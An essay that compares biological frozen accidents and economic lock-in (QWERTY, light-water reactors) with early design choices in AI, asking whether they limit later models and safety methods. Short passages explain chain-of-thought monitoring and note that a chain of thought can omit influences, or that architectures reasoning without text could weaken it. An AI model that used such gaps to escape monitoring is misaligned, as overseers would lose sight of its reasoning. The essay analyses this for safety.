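# Frozen accidents and AI architectures: whether early design choices limit later systems and the safety methods that work on them

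## What a frozen accident is, and the question it raises about AI

In evolutionary biology, a frozen accident is a feature that could have been different but can no longer change without great harm, because so much depends on it. The classic example is the genetic code, the table cells use to turn genes into proteins. Nearly every organism uses the same table. Crick (1968) asked why in *The Origin of the Genetic Code*. One of the two answers he considered was that the table formed largely by chance and then became too dangerous to change.

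AI may also have frozen accidents. Developers made a few early choices about how to build and train language models, and most later models repeat them. If some of those choices were accidents that are now too hard to undo, they may limit what later systems can do and which safety methods will work on them.

### Crick's two explanations of the genetic code

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and cells build nearly all of them from the same twenty kinds. A gene sets the order of the amino acids, and the cell first copies the gene into a strand of messenger RNA. The strand is made of four kinds of chemical base, U, C, A and G, which the cell reads in groups of three called codons. Of the 64 possible codons (4 × 4 × 4), 61 stand for an amino acid and three mark the end of a chain. Most amino acids therefore have more than one codon. Phenylalanine, for instance, has UUU and UUC.

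Small molecules called transfer RNAs match codons to amino acids. One end of a transfer RNA has three bases that pair with a codon, and the other end carries an amino acid that an enzyme attached beforehand. So UUU means phenylalanine only because the transfer RNA that pairs with UUU carries phenylalanine. If a mutation made it carry serine instead, UUU would mean serine everywhere in that cell.

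Crick described two extreme theories of why all organisms use the same table, and noted that many intermediate ones were possible. The stereochemical theory, whose main proponent was the microbiologist Carl Woese, holds that an amino acid such as phenylalanine has some physical affinity for its own codons, so any life made from these ingredients would end up with the same assignments. Crick doubted it. Researchers had already altered the three pairing bases on a tyrosine transfer RNA in the bacterium *E. coli*, and the molecule still seemed to accept tyrosine, which counts against those bases selecting the amino acid. He wanted the experiment repeated with proper measurements, and he thought biologists should keep pursuing the theory because, unlike its rival, it could be tested directly.

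Under the rival theory, the frozen accident theory, the code stays the same because today "any change would be lethal, or at least very strongly selected against". A cell uses one table for all its proteins, so changing the meaning of a single codon would immediately affect every protein whose gene contains it, and evolution has already finely tuned most of those proteins. Explaining why the table is the same everywhere also requires assuming that all life descends from one interbreeding population. In the theory's extreme form, the original assignments were pure chance.

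Crick thought the freezing was gradual. The earliest organisms probably made a small number of crude proteins out of a few amino acids. A new amino acid could then take over some existing codons if its benefit to at least one protein outweighed its harm to the others. The harm was smallest when the new amino acid resembled the one it replaced. As organisms came to make more and better proteins, the harm from any new amino acid grew until it outweighed any benefit. This history would also help explain why similar amino acids tend to have similar codons in the table, without implying that the table is the best one possible. Crick supposed that it had reached its present form "by a rather random path".

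Crick acknowledged that the theory was "too accommodating" because it could explain almost anything. Later findings have modified the theory without overturning it. Koonin (2017), in *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, points out that the code could have frozen without a strictly random start, and that the natural exceptions to the standard code are all small.

Some invented numbers show how quickly the cost builds up. Suppose a codon occurs at 1,000 sites across an organism's proteins, and that swapping its amino acid for another is harmless at any given site with probability 0.99. If the sites are independent of one another, the probability that the swap is harmless at all of them is

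0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. With only 10 sites it would be 0.90, and with 100 sites 0.37. Nothing about the codon differs between these cases except how much the organism has built on it. This growth in the cost of change, as later features come to depend on an earlier one, is entrenchment.

The formula assumes that sites are independent, which won't hold in real proteins. If sites tend to tolerate the swap or fail together, a harmless change is more likely than the formula gives. The calculation is also stricter than Crick's test, which required only that the benefits outweigh the harms. By his test, a swap that did damage at ten sites (the expected number here) could still spread if it helped enough elsewhere.

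### Frozen accidents and phenotypic constraints

An organism's phenotype is its observable form and behaviour, as distinct from its genes. A phenotypic constraint is a limit or bias in the bodily forms that an organism's inherited make-up and development can produce. Much of the modern argument about such constraints goes back to *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979). Gould and Lewontin criticised the habit of dividing an organism into separate traits and finding an adaptive purpose for each. They wanted biologists to treat organisms as wholes, whose ancestry, development and general build limit how they can evolve.

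In 1985 the biologist John Maynard Smith and colleagues defined a developmental constraint as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes", or a limit on how far phenotypes can vary, that comes from the structure, character, composition or dynamics of the developmental system. This became the standard definition, and the philosopher Ron Amundson quotes it in his 1994 paper *Two Concepts of Constraint*. Amundson explains that the word "constraint" causes confusion because students of adaptation use it for whatever keeps an organism from being as well adapted as it might be, while developmental biologists use it for a limit on form, whether or not the missing forms would have been an improvement.

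Amundson uses a thought experiment from the biologist Pere Alberch to help distinguish a developmental constraint from a frozen accident. When the known forms of some group of animals are plotted on a chart, they fall into clusters with empty space between them. In the experiment, one cluster breeds for many generations with as little selection and as much mutation as possible, and researchers record the embryos that die. If the descendants spread smoothly into the gaps, selection had been keeping the gaps empty. If most of the gaps remain, development cannot produce the missing forms.

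The genetic code resembles the case where selection keeps the gaps empty, because cells can produce variant readings of codons. In *E. coli*, for example, an altered tyrosine tRNA pairs with the codon UAG, which is normally a stop signal. On Crick's theory, large departures from the code are missing because they do too much harm. A developmental constraint in the strict sense is a gap in the supply of variants, and it may not result from an accident. Wagner (2011), in *Genotype networks shed light on evolutionary constraints*, counts physics and chemistry among the causes of constraint, and those apply to every lineage whatever its history.

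The line between developmental constraint and selection is not always clear. Richardson and Chipman (2003), in *Developmental constraints in a comparative framework*, accept this and say that some developmental constraints work through selection. Galis (2018), in *Development and evolutionary constraints in animals*, attributes several ancient limits on animal bodies, including the rule that specialised cells do not divide, to the many harmful side effects of any mutation that disturbs them. Crick gave a very similar reason for the freezing of the genetic code.

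A frozen accident can also create a phenotypic constraint. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen (1999) built a simple mathematical model of this in *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*. In their example, strings of 15 ones and zeros reproduce with copying errors, and fitter strings leave more copies. A string gains fitness if its first five digits are all ones or all zeros, and chance settles which of these openings the population finds first. The next improvement depends on digits 9 to 15 after the ones, but on digits 8 to 10 after the zeros. Going back would mean giving up the fitness already gained, so a population that has found one opening rarely reaches the improvements that follow the other. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen chose these branches themselves, and they leave it to experiment to determine which branching patterns real organisms have.

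### The parts of a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. People choose its architecture, the fixed plan of the network's parts and connections. Training then sets its weights, the numbers that fill in the plan, of which there are often many billions. Weights learned under one architecture usually do not fit another.

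The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large language models since 2017 have used the transformer, an architecture introduced that year in the paper "Attention Is All You Need" (Dubach, *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*). A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw in information from other positions, giving more weight to some than to others, and a further calculation then reworks the result at each position. From the final layer, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

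Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Later training uses narrower material, such as examples of good answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Much of a chatbot's tendency to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests comes from this later training. The order of the stages, their data and their objectives make up the training recipe.

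A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can take before it writes something. It can get round this limit by writing out intermediate work, called a chain of thought, and reading it back. This matters for safety because a person or another model can check the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, although it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

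### Putting the question to AI

A frozen accident in AI is an early choice that was contingent, meaning that it depended on earlier events that could have gone differently, and that has since become entrenched. Whether anyone should mind depends on whether the choice is also limiting, meaning that it now prevents something people want. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

A choice can be entrenched without having been an accident. If the stereochemical theory had been right, the genetic code's assignments would have been more or less inevitable, but the code would be just as hard to change. Likewise, an architecture may be used everywhere because it is the best anyone could have found.

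A component's usefulness also doesn't prove that it is entrenched. In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) compiled 568 published tests in which researchers removed a major component from a neural network, and reports that 68% of the removals did harm. Software extracted most of the wider dataset from the papers, so the exact share is uncertain. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows only that most of these components helped the networks that had them. Developers might still be able to build a different network that works as well without them.

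A choice can be both contingent and entrenched without being limiting. If two amino acids swapped codons in an organism's genetic code, and all its genes were respelled to match, the organism would make exactly the same proteins as before. The main difference would be in which changes a single mutation could cause. So even if the assignment of codons is a frozen accident, it puts few proteins out of reach. The choice of the twenty amino acids is more limiting. Crick thought that both the number of amino acids and which ones were included were at least partly historical accident, and most organisms cannot make a protein that needs some other amino acid.

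Discussions of AI can also confuse the claim that AI design has reached lock-in with the claim that a better design is being missed. Lock-in is the economic term for a state in which people could leave an established choice but switching would take more than they are willing to give up. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) comes close to the first claim when it calls machine learning research "extremely path dependent", meaning that the order of early events affects where it ends up. It argues that the direction of some research is arbitrary and that switching is hard, partly because so much time has already gone into shared software. These points concern contingency and entrenchment. Showing that early choices also limit later systems would require evidence that a better design is being missed. Dubach quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling students he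 would bet on another architecture bringing as large a gain as the transformer did over its predecessor, but his bet doesn't show that such an architecture exists.

The other claim is that lock-in rules out safety methods. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices, including the procedures developers use to align a model's behaviour with their intentions, that leave lasting traces in later models. His evidence is mostly that models from different companies and countries behave differently. This makes it likely that early choices leave traces, but it does not establish that developers can't remove them or that they interfere with any safety method.

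Either claim could be true without the other. If nobody can switch away from the transformer, the tools researchers have made for examining transformers will stay useful, and the lock-in will benefit safety work. If switching is easy, a new architecture that did more of its reasoning without writing it out could make reading chains of thought much less useful, even though no early design choice was frozen.

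Lock-in itself does the damage only in a narrower case, which resembles that of the twenty amino acids. In this case, people want a safety method that the established design cannot support, and another design could support it, but developers will not pay to switch. How often this happens depends partly on whether developers can change many parts of a system at once. In his original argument, Crick allowed that an organism might survive a change to its genetic code if many other mutations occurred at the same time to correct the resulting mistakes. Cells cannot coordinate those mutations, but developers can retrain a model from scratch and rewrite the software around it in the same release, so a change mostly takes money and time.

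## Models of lock-in, and the disputed cases of keyboards and reactors

Crick proposed that the genetic code froze because so much inside each cell came to depend on it. A technology can also become hard to leave because so many people use it. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled how this happens, and they disagree about whether it often leaves people with a worse technology than they could have had.

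### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist Brian Arthur. Its best-known version appeared in 1989, but Arthur had already worked out the main results in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each has to choose A or B on the spot and keep it. Half the buyers are of type R, who prefer A if all else is equal, and half are of type S, who prefer B. They arrive in random order. Each technology also improves as more people adopt it, because experience leads to better versions. A buyer's payoff therefore depends on n_A and n_B, the numbers who have already chosen each one. With some invented numbers:

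| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + n_A | 8 + n_B |
| Type S | 8 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

At the start, an R takes A and an S takes B. If A leads by exactly two, an S is indifferent, and we can suppose that a coin toss decides. Once A leads by three, 8 + n_A is greater than 10 + n_B, so an S also chooses A, as does every later buyer of either type. The same holds for B with the types reversed.

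Suppose the first five buyers are R, S, R, R and R. Four of them take A and one takes B, so A leads by three. If the next buyer is an S, A is worth 8 + 4 = 12 to that buyer and B is worth 10 + 1 = 11. The S takes A, which lengthens A's lead and gives the next S more reason to do the same, so nobody chooses B again.

The lead goes up and down at random until one side is ahead by three. This must happen eventually, and with these numbers it takes about six buyers on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but if the first buyer is an R, A's chance rises to 5 in 7, or about 71%. Someone who knew every buyer's preferences but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which.

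Leaving A also gets more expensive as more buyers take it. Just after A has won in the example, a subsidy of slightly more than one unit would persuade the next S to take B. After another hundred buyers have taken A, the subsidy would have to exceed 101 units.

This lock-in happens only if payoffs rise with adoption. When payoffs stay constant, every R chooses A and every S chooses B. The lead still fluctuates, but it grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 buyers, a typical lead is about 100, which leaves each technology within roughly half a percentage point of an equal share. When payoffs fall with adoption, a large enough lead makes new buyers choose the other technology. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If each earlier adopter subtracted one from the payoffs in the table instead of adding one, every new buyer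 would choose B once A led by three, so A's lead could never grow beyond three.

Rising payoffs aren't always enough for lock-in either. Arthur points out that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of adoption level off. In the example, if popularity could never add more than one unit, an S would get at most 9 from A and at least 10 from B, and both technologies would survive. Lock-in depends on whether the advantage of being popular can outgrow the differences in what people need.

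Neither technology in this example is better, so the resulting choice is contingent and entrenched but not limiting. The model can produce a limiting choice when the two technologies improve at different rates. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, examines at length a numerical example from Arthur's 1989 paper. In that example, the first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B. B improves faster, and beyond thirty adoptions it would give adopters more than A. But the first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and B never reaches thirty adoptions.

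Liebowitz and Margolis reply that this result depends on buyers knowing very little. If all buyers could see the payoffs and expected a large market, they could settle on B from the start. If only one company understood B's potential, it could buy the rights to B, sell it at a loss to early adopters and recover the money later. They also ask why anyone would adopt early when waiting pays better. Arthur had ruled out these possibilities by assuming that buyers cannot wait and that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. His model therefore applies best to technologies that nobody owns and whose later improvement is hard to foresee.

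### Dependence on parts instead of users

Biological features usually become hard to change for a different reason, which is that other features depend on them. In the 1970s, the Austrian zoologist Rupert Riedl described features of organisms as carrying a burden that grows with the number of other features that depend on them. In the 1980s, the philosopher William Wimsatt developed a similar idea, generative entrenchment, which is the extent to which later steps in an organism's development rely on a feature. On both accounts, the features with the most depending on them should change least over evolutionary time, for much the same reason Crick gave for why the genetic code froze.

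A standard example is the notochord, a stiff rod that runs along the back of every vertebrate embryo. Adult mammals keep only traces of it, in the discs between the bones of the spine. But in the embryo it sends signals that help to form the spinal cord, so evolution could not easily have dropped it without disrupting the spinal cord's development.

This mechanism differs from Arthur's because it works even with only one user. The only typist in the world would gain nothing from a keyboard's popularity, but a mutation that changed the meaning of a common codon would still kill the only bacterium in the world, because the damage happens inside the cell. People can escape a choice held in place by the number of users if they all switch together. That doesn't help when dependent parts hold the choice in place, because someone has to change those parts.

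The possible frozen accidents in AI would have different causes. If lock-in explains why rival laboratories all use transformers, the mechanism must be largely the one Arthur described, with chips, software and skills improving for whichever architecture is already popular. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls one version of this "the hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips. Any difficulty in converting a trained model to another design would instead come from dependence, because training has fitted the model's weights to the original design. Conversion would be just as hard if nobody else used that design.

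If later training cannot remove an effect of early training from a model, the cause would also have to be dependence. For the effect to last through a lineage of models, developers must also keep reusing the same weights, data or design. Both mechanisms could apply to methods for interpreting and aligning models, because a method may work only on one kind of internal structure, and researchers may develop methods only for the structure that most people use.

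Monitoring a model's chain of thought is a less familiar case. This safety method depends on the model reasoning in readable text, but that dependence may do little to keep developers from changing the design. A developer that changes it loses a safety check but may gain a more capable product, and other people may bear much of the added risk, whereas an organism that loses an entrenched feature suffers the consequences itself.

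### Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees

An early event can decide an outcome without anyone having made a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore divide path dependence into three degrees, according to what people knew and what they could have done about it.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, someone who happens to part their hair on the left as a child may do so for life. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore do not count the result as inefficient, though people may regret it. In the third degree, people chose the worse option even though they could have known that a better, feasible one existed. The third degree also covers cases where people know today that switching would be worth its cost but fail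 to switch.

They use the contest between the Beta and VHS video formats to illustrate the difference. If the formats were equally good, VHS's victory was at most first-degree path dependence. If Beta later proved better in ways that no one had foreseen, it was second-degree. If most buyers preferred Beta at the time, and chose VHS only because they didn't know that others shared their preference, it was third-degree. In their account, none of these cases fits the actual history well. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. Buyers nevertheless preferred VHS, which used a larger cassette that could record for longer, and it was outselling Beta within months of its American launch in 1977.

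The dispute depends largely on what counts as a "feasible" alternative. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of getting everyone to agree like any other cost. If coordinating millions of people would cost more than the better standard is worth, then in their view no feasible alternative existed. The economic historian Paul David, in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), calls this whole way of reasoning circular because it assumes that markets would already have corrected any serious failure. A switch can be unprofitable for each person who considers it even when it would be worthwhile for the group as a whole.

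Both sides have a point, partly because they are asking different questions. The three degrees are a good test of whether somebody made an avoidable error, and so of whether a government might have done better, but a poor test of whether a choice limits later options. If an architecture chosen for good reasons in 2017 ruled out a safety method that people now want, that would be second-degree path dependence. The method would be unavailable even though nobody was to blame.

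### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In his machine, each key swung a metal bar up against the paper, and bars struck in quick succession tended to jam. Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and made the last few changes to the layout.

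QWERTY's position was not yet secure at the start of the 1880s, when David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Inventors were already building typewriters without the troublesome typebars. Some of these used what their makers called the Ideal keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these typebar-free machines began offering QWERTY as well.

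David gives three reasons. First, a typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists knew its layout, and learning a layout was worth more to a typist if employers had the machines. Second, this made any layout cheaper to use overall as it became more common. Third, touch typists could not easily relearn, whereas manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. The first two reasons closely match Arthur's rising payoffs. The third resembles burden, since the obstacle to switching is a skill that one person has built on one layout.

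David also argued that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to David, these showed that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout would recover its cost within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), their article for general readers in Reason, describes the Navy report, which they had finally tracked down. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others, who started at 29 words a minute, took further training on QWERTY and gained 28%.

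The two gains are not comparable, because the Navy calculated them differently. It compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, but the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group, which counts some of the early improvement as part of the starting speed. By Liebowitz and Margolis's calculation, using the four-test average for the starting speed was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The report did not explain how the Navy had chosen the typists. Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies during the war, and by one later account he ran the experiment himself.

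A trial for the US government in the 1950s, led by Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University, reached the opposite conclusion. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on a Dvorak keyboard. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, but improved more slowly than the QWERTY group. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of switching. Supporters of Dvorak dispute this trial as well, and Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports their complaint that Liebowitz and Margolis left out relevant facts about Strong.

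Even a result that slightly favours Dvorak makes switching look unattractive. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. If the training hours produced no useful work, a typist would need about 4,000 hours of typing to make up the lost time, or roughly two years of full-time work. The study also had no comparison group training on QWERTY, so some of the 2.6% may have come from practice alone.

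The economist Neil Kay later questioned whether the layout was an accident. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), he worked out which letters sat on neighbouring bars in an 1896 Remington and counted how often those pairs occur in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. With QWERTY, a typist would strike two neighbouring bars in succession about once every 860 words, compared with once every 27 words for Dvorak's layout and once every 14 for an alphabetical layout on the same machine. Kay concludes that QWERTY was an excellent solution to the jamming problem and that luck had nothing to do with its success.

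But this does not make QWERTY a good solution for later machines. In 1897 Underwood introduced a typewriter whose bars struck the front of the paper, so typists could see what they were writing. The new arrangement of the bars removed QWERTY's advantage, and jams troubled typists for decades. Kay accepts that Underwood used QWERTY anyway because it had become locked in. He adds that Dvorak's layout would have jammed less on these machines.

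Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "accident". In a 1999 essay, David wrote that a historical accident can be a deliberate, rational choice made for reasons unrelated to what is now at stake. Sholes arranged his keys to suit a mechanism that no longer exists, so QWERTY is an accident in this sense even if Kay is right about how well it worked.

QWERTY therefore passes the tests of contingency and entrenchment, but there is little evidence that it is limiting. Its entrenchment also depends much less on the number of other QWERTY typists than it did in 1895, because anyone can now switch a computer to Dvorak in its settings. Liebowitz and Margolis take the small number of people who switch as a sign that Dvorak offers little. That is probably right, but most people wouldn't spend the hundred or so hours of retraining for a moderately better keyboard either.

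### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combine gas cooling with graphite to slow the neutrons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate. It cites the economist Robin Cowan's 1990 study *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* for the view that light water won largely for non-technological reasons.

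In Cowan's account, light water became the leading design for civilian reactors partly because the US Navy had chosen it for submarines. The Navy needed a compact reactor and settled on light water in the early 1950s. When the government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, the naval programme had the most developed design, and the country's first large nuclear station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, grew out of that programme. Light water then benefited from American subsidies and exports, and from the experience gained with each new plant.

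*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history prepared for the US Department of Energy, describes one well-informed buyer comparing the options and choosing, whereas Arthur's model has many small buyers arriving in random order. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government body that controlled the technology, paid for experimental and demonstration reactors of several kinds. Light-water designs proved the cheapest and most reliable to run, and the Commission largely stopped supporting the others before commercial competition began.

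The trials are weaker evidence than they seem, though. Light water had already had years of naval development when they began, and Arthur warns that when a technology improves with use, its superiority may be as much a result of its adoption as a cause. The summary by Gillespie and colleagues lists heavy-water, fast breeder, sodium-graphite and organic-moderated reactors among the designs that failed in the United States. It doesn't mention gas-cooled reactors, the early favourites, so we can't tell from it whether they would have done better with equal support.

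The later history fits Arthur's model only in part. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse offered light-water plants at a fixed price, and lost heavily on the fourteen they sold that way. The low prices encouraged other utilities to order plants without a fixed price. By the time the first full-scale commercial plants were running, utilities had ordered another 70 gigawatts of capacity, with almost no information about what a plant would cost to build or run. Buyers followed one another, as in the model, but did not get the payoff they expected. Construction costs rose as the industry gained experience, partly because of delays, stricter safety rules and larger, more complicated designs.

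Rising costs do not show that another reactor would have been cheaper, since the same delays and rules might have affected any design. David cites light water as a clear case of a suboptimal technology, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The choice probably depended on the Navy's needs, and light water's dominance among the plants now under construction suggests that it is entrenched. No rival received the same development, so we do not know whether the choice prevented a better reactor. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, this is second-degree path dependence at most, unless someone can show that the Commission had good reason at the time to expect another design to do better.

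### Patching a standard, and leaving one

People who are stuck with an old choice often pay to work around it. Early programmers saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, and by the late 1990s companies and governments were repairing their software so that it would not treat 2000 as 1900. David put the expected cost of the repairs at $300 billion. He argues that the cost of the original choice should include such repairs, and that researchers leave them out when they consider only whether switching today is worthwhile. At each point another repair may be cheaper than starting again, even when the repairs together cost more than a better choice would have.

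Sweden abandoned a standard altogether when it changed the side of the road it drove on. Arthur introduces his model with the same choice, on an island where drivers may use either side. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it, and a small reward for driving on the other side would persuade nobody. Swedes drove on the left, although their neighbours on land drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters opposed changing. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963, and the whole country moved to the right early on the morning of 3 September 1967. The project took a little over four years and cost about 600 million kronor, or around $120 million at the time.

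No driver could have made this change alone. Once the state had ordered everyone to switch at the same moment, the number of people driving on the left was no longer a reason to keep driving there. The remaining costs came from things built for the old rule, such as road signs, junctions, and buses whose doors would be on the wrong side under the new one.

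## Experiments on reversing and replaying evolution

A lineage of organisms can't switch all at once the way Sweden's drivers did. It changes by one or a few mutations at a time, and the organisms at every stage have to survive and reproduce. A better arrangement may therefore be out of reach because every route to it passes through some intermediate stage that isn't viable. Biologists have looked for such blocked routes by rebuilding ancient proteins, reviving frozen bacteria and breeding butterflies with unusual wings.

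### Reversing a hormone receptor

The glucocorticoid receptor is a protein that switches genes on when the hormone cortisol binds to it. Humans and other vertebrates use it to regulate their long-term response to stress. An ancient version was less selective, responding weakly to cortisol and more strongly to the hormones aldosterone and deoxycorticosterone.

In *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009) tested whether the modern kind of receptor could evolve back into the ancient kind. They worked out the probable sequences of two ancestral receptors from those of 60 living relatives, made the genes, and put them into hamster cells that produced a light-emitting enzyme whenever the receptor was active. The older receptor, from the last common ancestor of sharks and bony fish, responded to all three hormones.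 The later one, from the ancestor of ray-finned fish and land vertebrates, responded only to cortisol. About 40 million years and 37 amino-acid changes separate them.

Seven of the 37 changes are enough to turn the older receptor into one that responds only to cortisol. Two of them moved a coil called helix 7 and let the protein form a bond with cortisol that it cannot form with the other hormones. Three more removed the remaining response to those hormones. The last two stabilized the protein, which would not have worked with the other changes alone.

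Bridgham and colleagues tried to restore the older receptor's function by reversing these seven changes in the later receptor. The resulting protein did not respond to any hormone, even at very high doses. The same seven amino acids had worked well in the older receptor, so some of the other 30 changes had to be interfering with them.

To find these, the team looked for positions where nearly all present-day receptors that still respond to the older hormones have kept the original amino acid, and found six. In a crystal structure of the later receptor, five of the six were on helix 7 or interacted with it. Restoring those five amino acids as well made the nonfunctional protein work again, with the older receptor's sensitivity to all three hormones and preference for aldosterone.

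| Receptor | Response |
|---|---|
| Older receptor | All three hormones |
| Later receptor | Cortisol only |
| Later receptor with the seven changes reversed | None |
| Later receptor with the seven and the five reversed | All three hormones, slightly less sensitive than the older receptor |

This is an example of epistasis, in which one mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. After helix 7 had moved, the five later changes either improved the response to cortisol or made no difference, so they could spread. But they also removed the supports that had held the helix in its old position. Moving the helix back without those supports stops the protein from working.

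Evolution could in principle restore the supports first and then move the helix back, but selection would not favour the first step. While the helix is in its new position, restoring the five old amino acids does not improve the old function and usually makes the protein worse. Four of the five also work in pairs, so restoring only one of a pair has little or no effect. Bridgham and colleagues call this a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction, because each change was easy to make and hard to undo.

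Without selection to favour them, the five reversals are unlikely to all spread through the population. If each had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of spreading by luck in some long period, and they were independent, the chance that all five would spread is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. The chance would be even lower if any of them did harm.

Bridgham and colleagues escaped the ratchet by changing twelve amino acids at once, much as engineers now change many parts of a genome together. They could not rule out an indirect route back through mutations they did not test. It seems unlikely, because those mutations would have to make room for the helix in its old position and bring some benefit before the helix moved there.

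The experiment is strong evidence of entrenchment, and it shows that small later improvements can entrench an earlier change even when they have nothing to do with preserving it. It is weaker evidence that the animals lost anything. Vertebrates have a separate mineralocorticoid receptor that kept the old amino acids at these sites and still responds to aldosterone, so the body has the old function even though the ratchet limits how the other protein can evolve.

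### How lucky the receptor had to be

Reversal experiments do not show whether the original change was an accident. Harms and Thornton (2014) examined this question in *Historical contingency and its biophysical basis in glucocorticoid receptor evolution* by studying the two mutations that stabilised the protein. Biologists call such mutations permissive because they do nothing noticeable themselves but allow later mutations to work. Selection for a response to cortisol could not have favoured them in advance, so they had to spread by luck or for some unrelated reason. If hundreds of other mutations could have done the same job, one was bound to turn up eventually, but if almost none could, the modern receptor depended on an unlikely event.

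Harms and Thornton took the older receptor and added the changes that switch its function, but left out the two permissive ones. The resulting protein barely worked. They made thousands of random mutants of it and put them into yeast that grew well only if the receptor responded to cortisol. The roughly 12,500 clones they screened contained about 3,650 different variants. Three single mutations and one pair restored the response about as well as the historical permissive pair had.

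A permissive mutation also has to be harmless before the switch, because some ancestor had to survive with it. None of the four was harmless in the older receptor. Each of the three single mutations activated genes even without the hormone, and the pair stopped the protein from working.

This was because a permissive mutation had to meet three physical requirements. It had to stabilize the particular parts of the protein that the switch would loosen, not just the protein in general. When Harms and Thornton added two mutations that stabilized a distant part of the protein, its sensitivity to cortisol fell about tenfold. A permissive mutation also had to preserve the balance between the receptor's "on" and "off" shapes, and it had to fit the protein both before and after helix 7 moved.

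Harms and Thornton conclude that fewer than one in 3,660 variants near the ancestral protein would have been permissive. This is slightly overstated, because finding none in 3,660 random tries is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of about one in 1,200. The screen also tested 71% of the single amino-acid changes that one DNA mutation could produce, but fewer than two in every thousand of the million or so possible pairs, and the permissive change that evolved was a pair. Any given pair is very unlikely to arise without selection, but the chance that some permissive pair arises depends on how many there are, which nobody has counted.

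The screen also held the function-switching mutations fixed. Other mutations might have made the receptor specific to cortisol in another way, or a different protein might have taken on that function. Harms and Thornton argue, plausibly but without testing it, that any similar rearrangement of this receptor would loosen the same parts and need the same rare kind of support.

### The citrate replays

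In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it play again, and regretted that nobody could do the experiment. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski had started an experiment that makes a small version of this possible. He founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone and kept them in separate flasks under the same conditions. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which can be thawed and grown again.

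The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as much citrate, which they ordinarily can't take in when oxygen is present. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traces the recipe to the microbiologist Bernard Davis, who found in the 1940s that citrate helped penicillin kill bacteria in a procedure he was developing. Citrate also helps the cells obtain iron, but that takes far less of it. Other laboratories adopted the recipe for other purposes without changing the amount of citrate.

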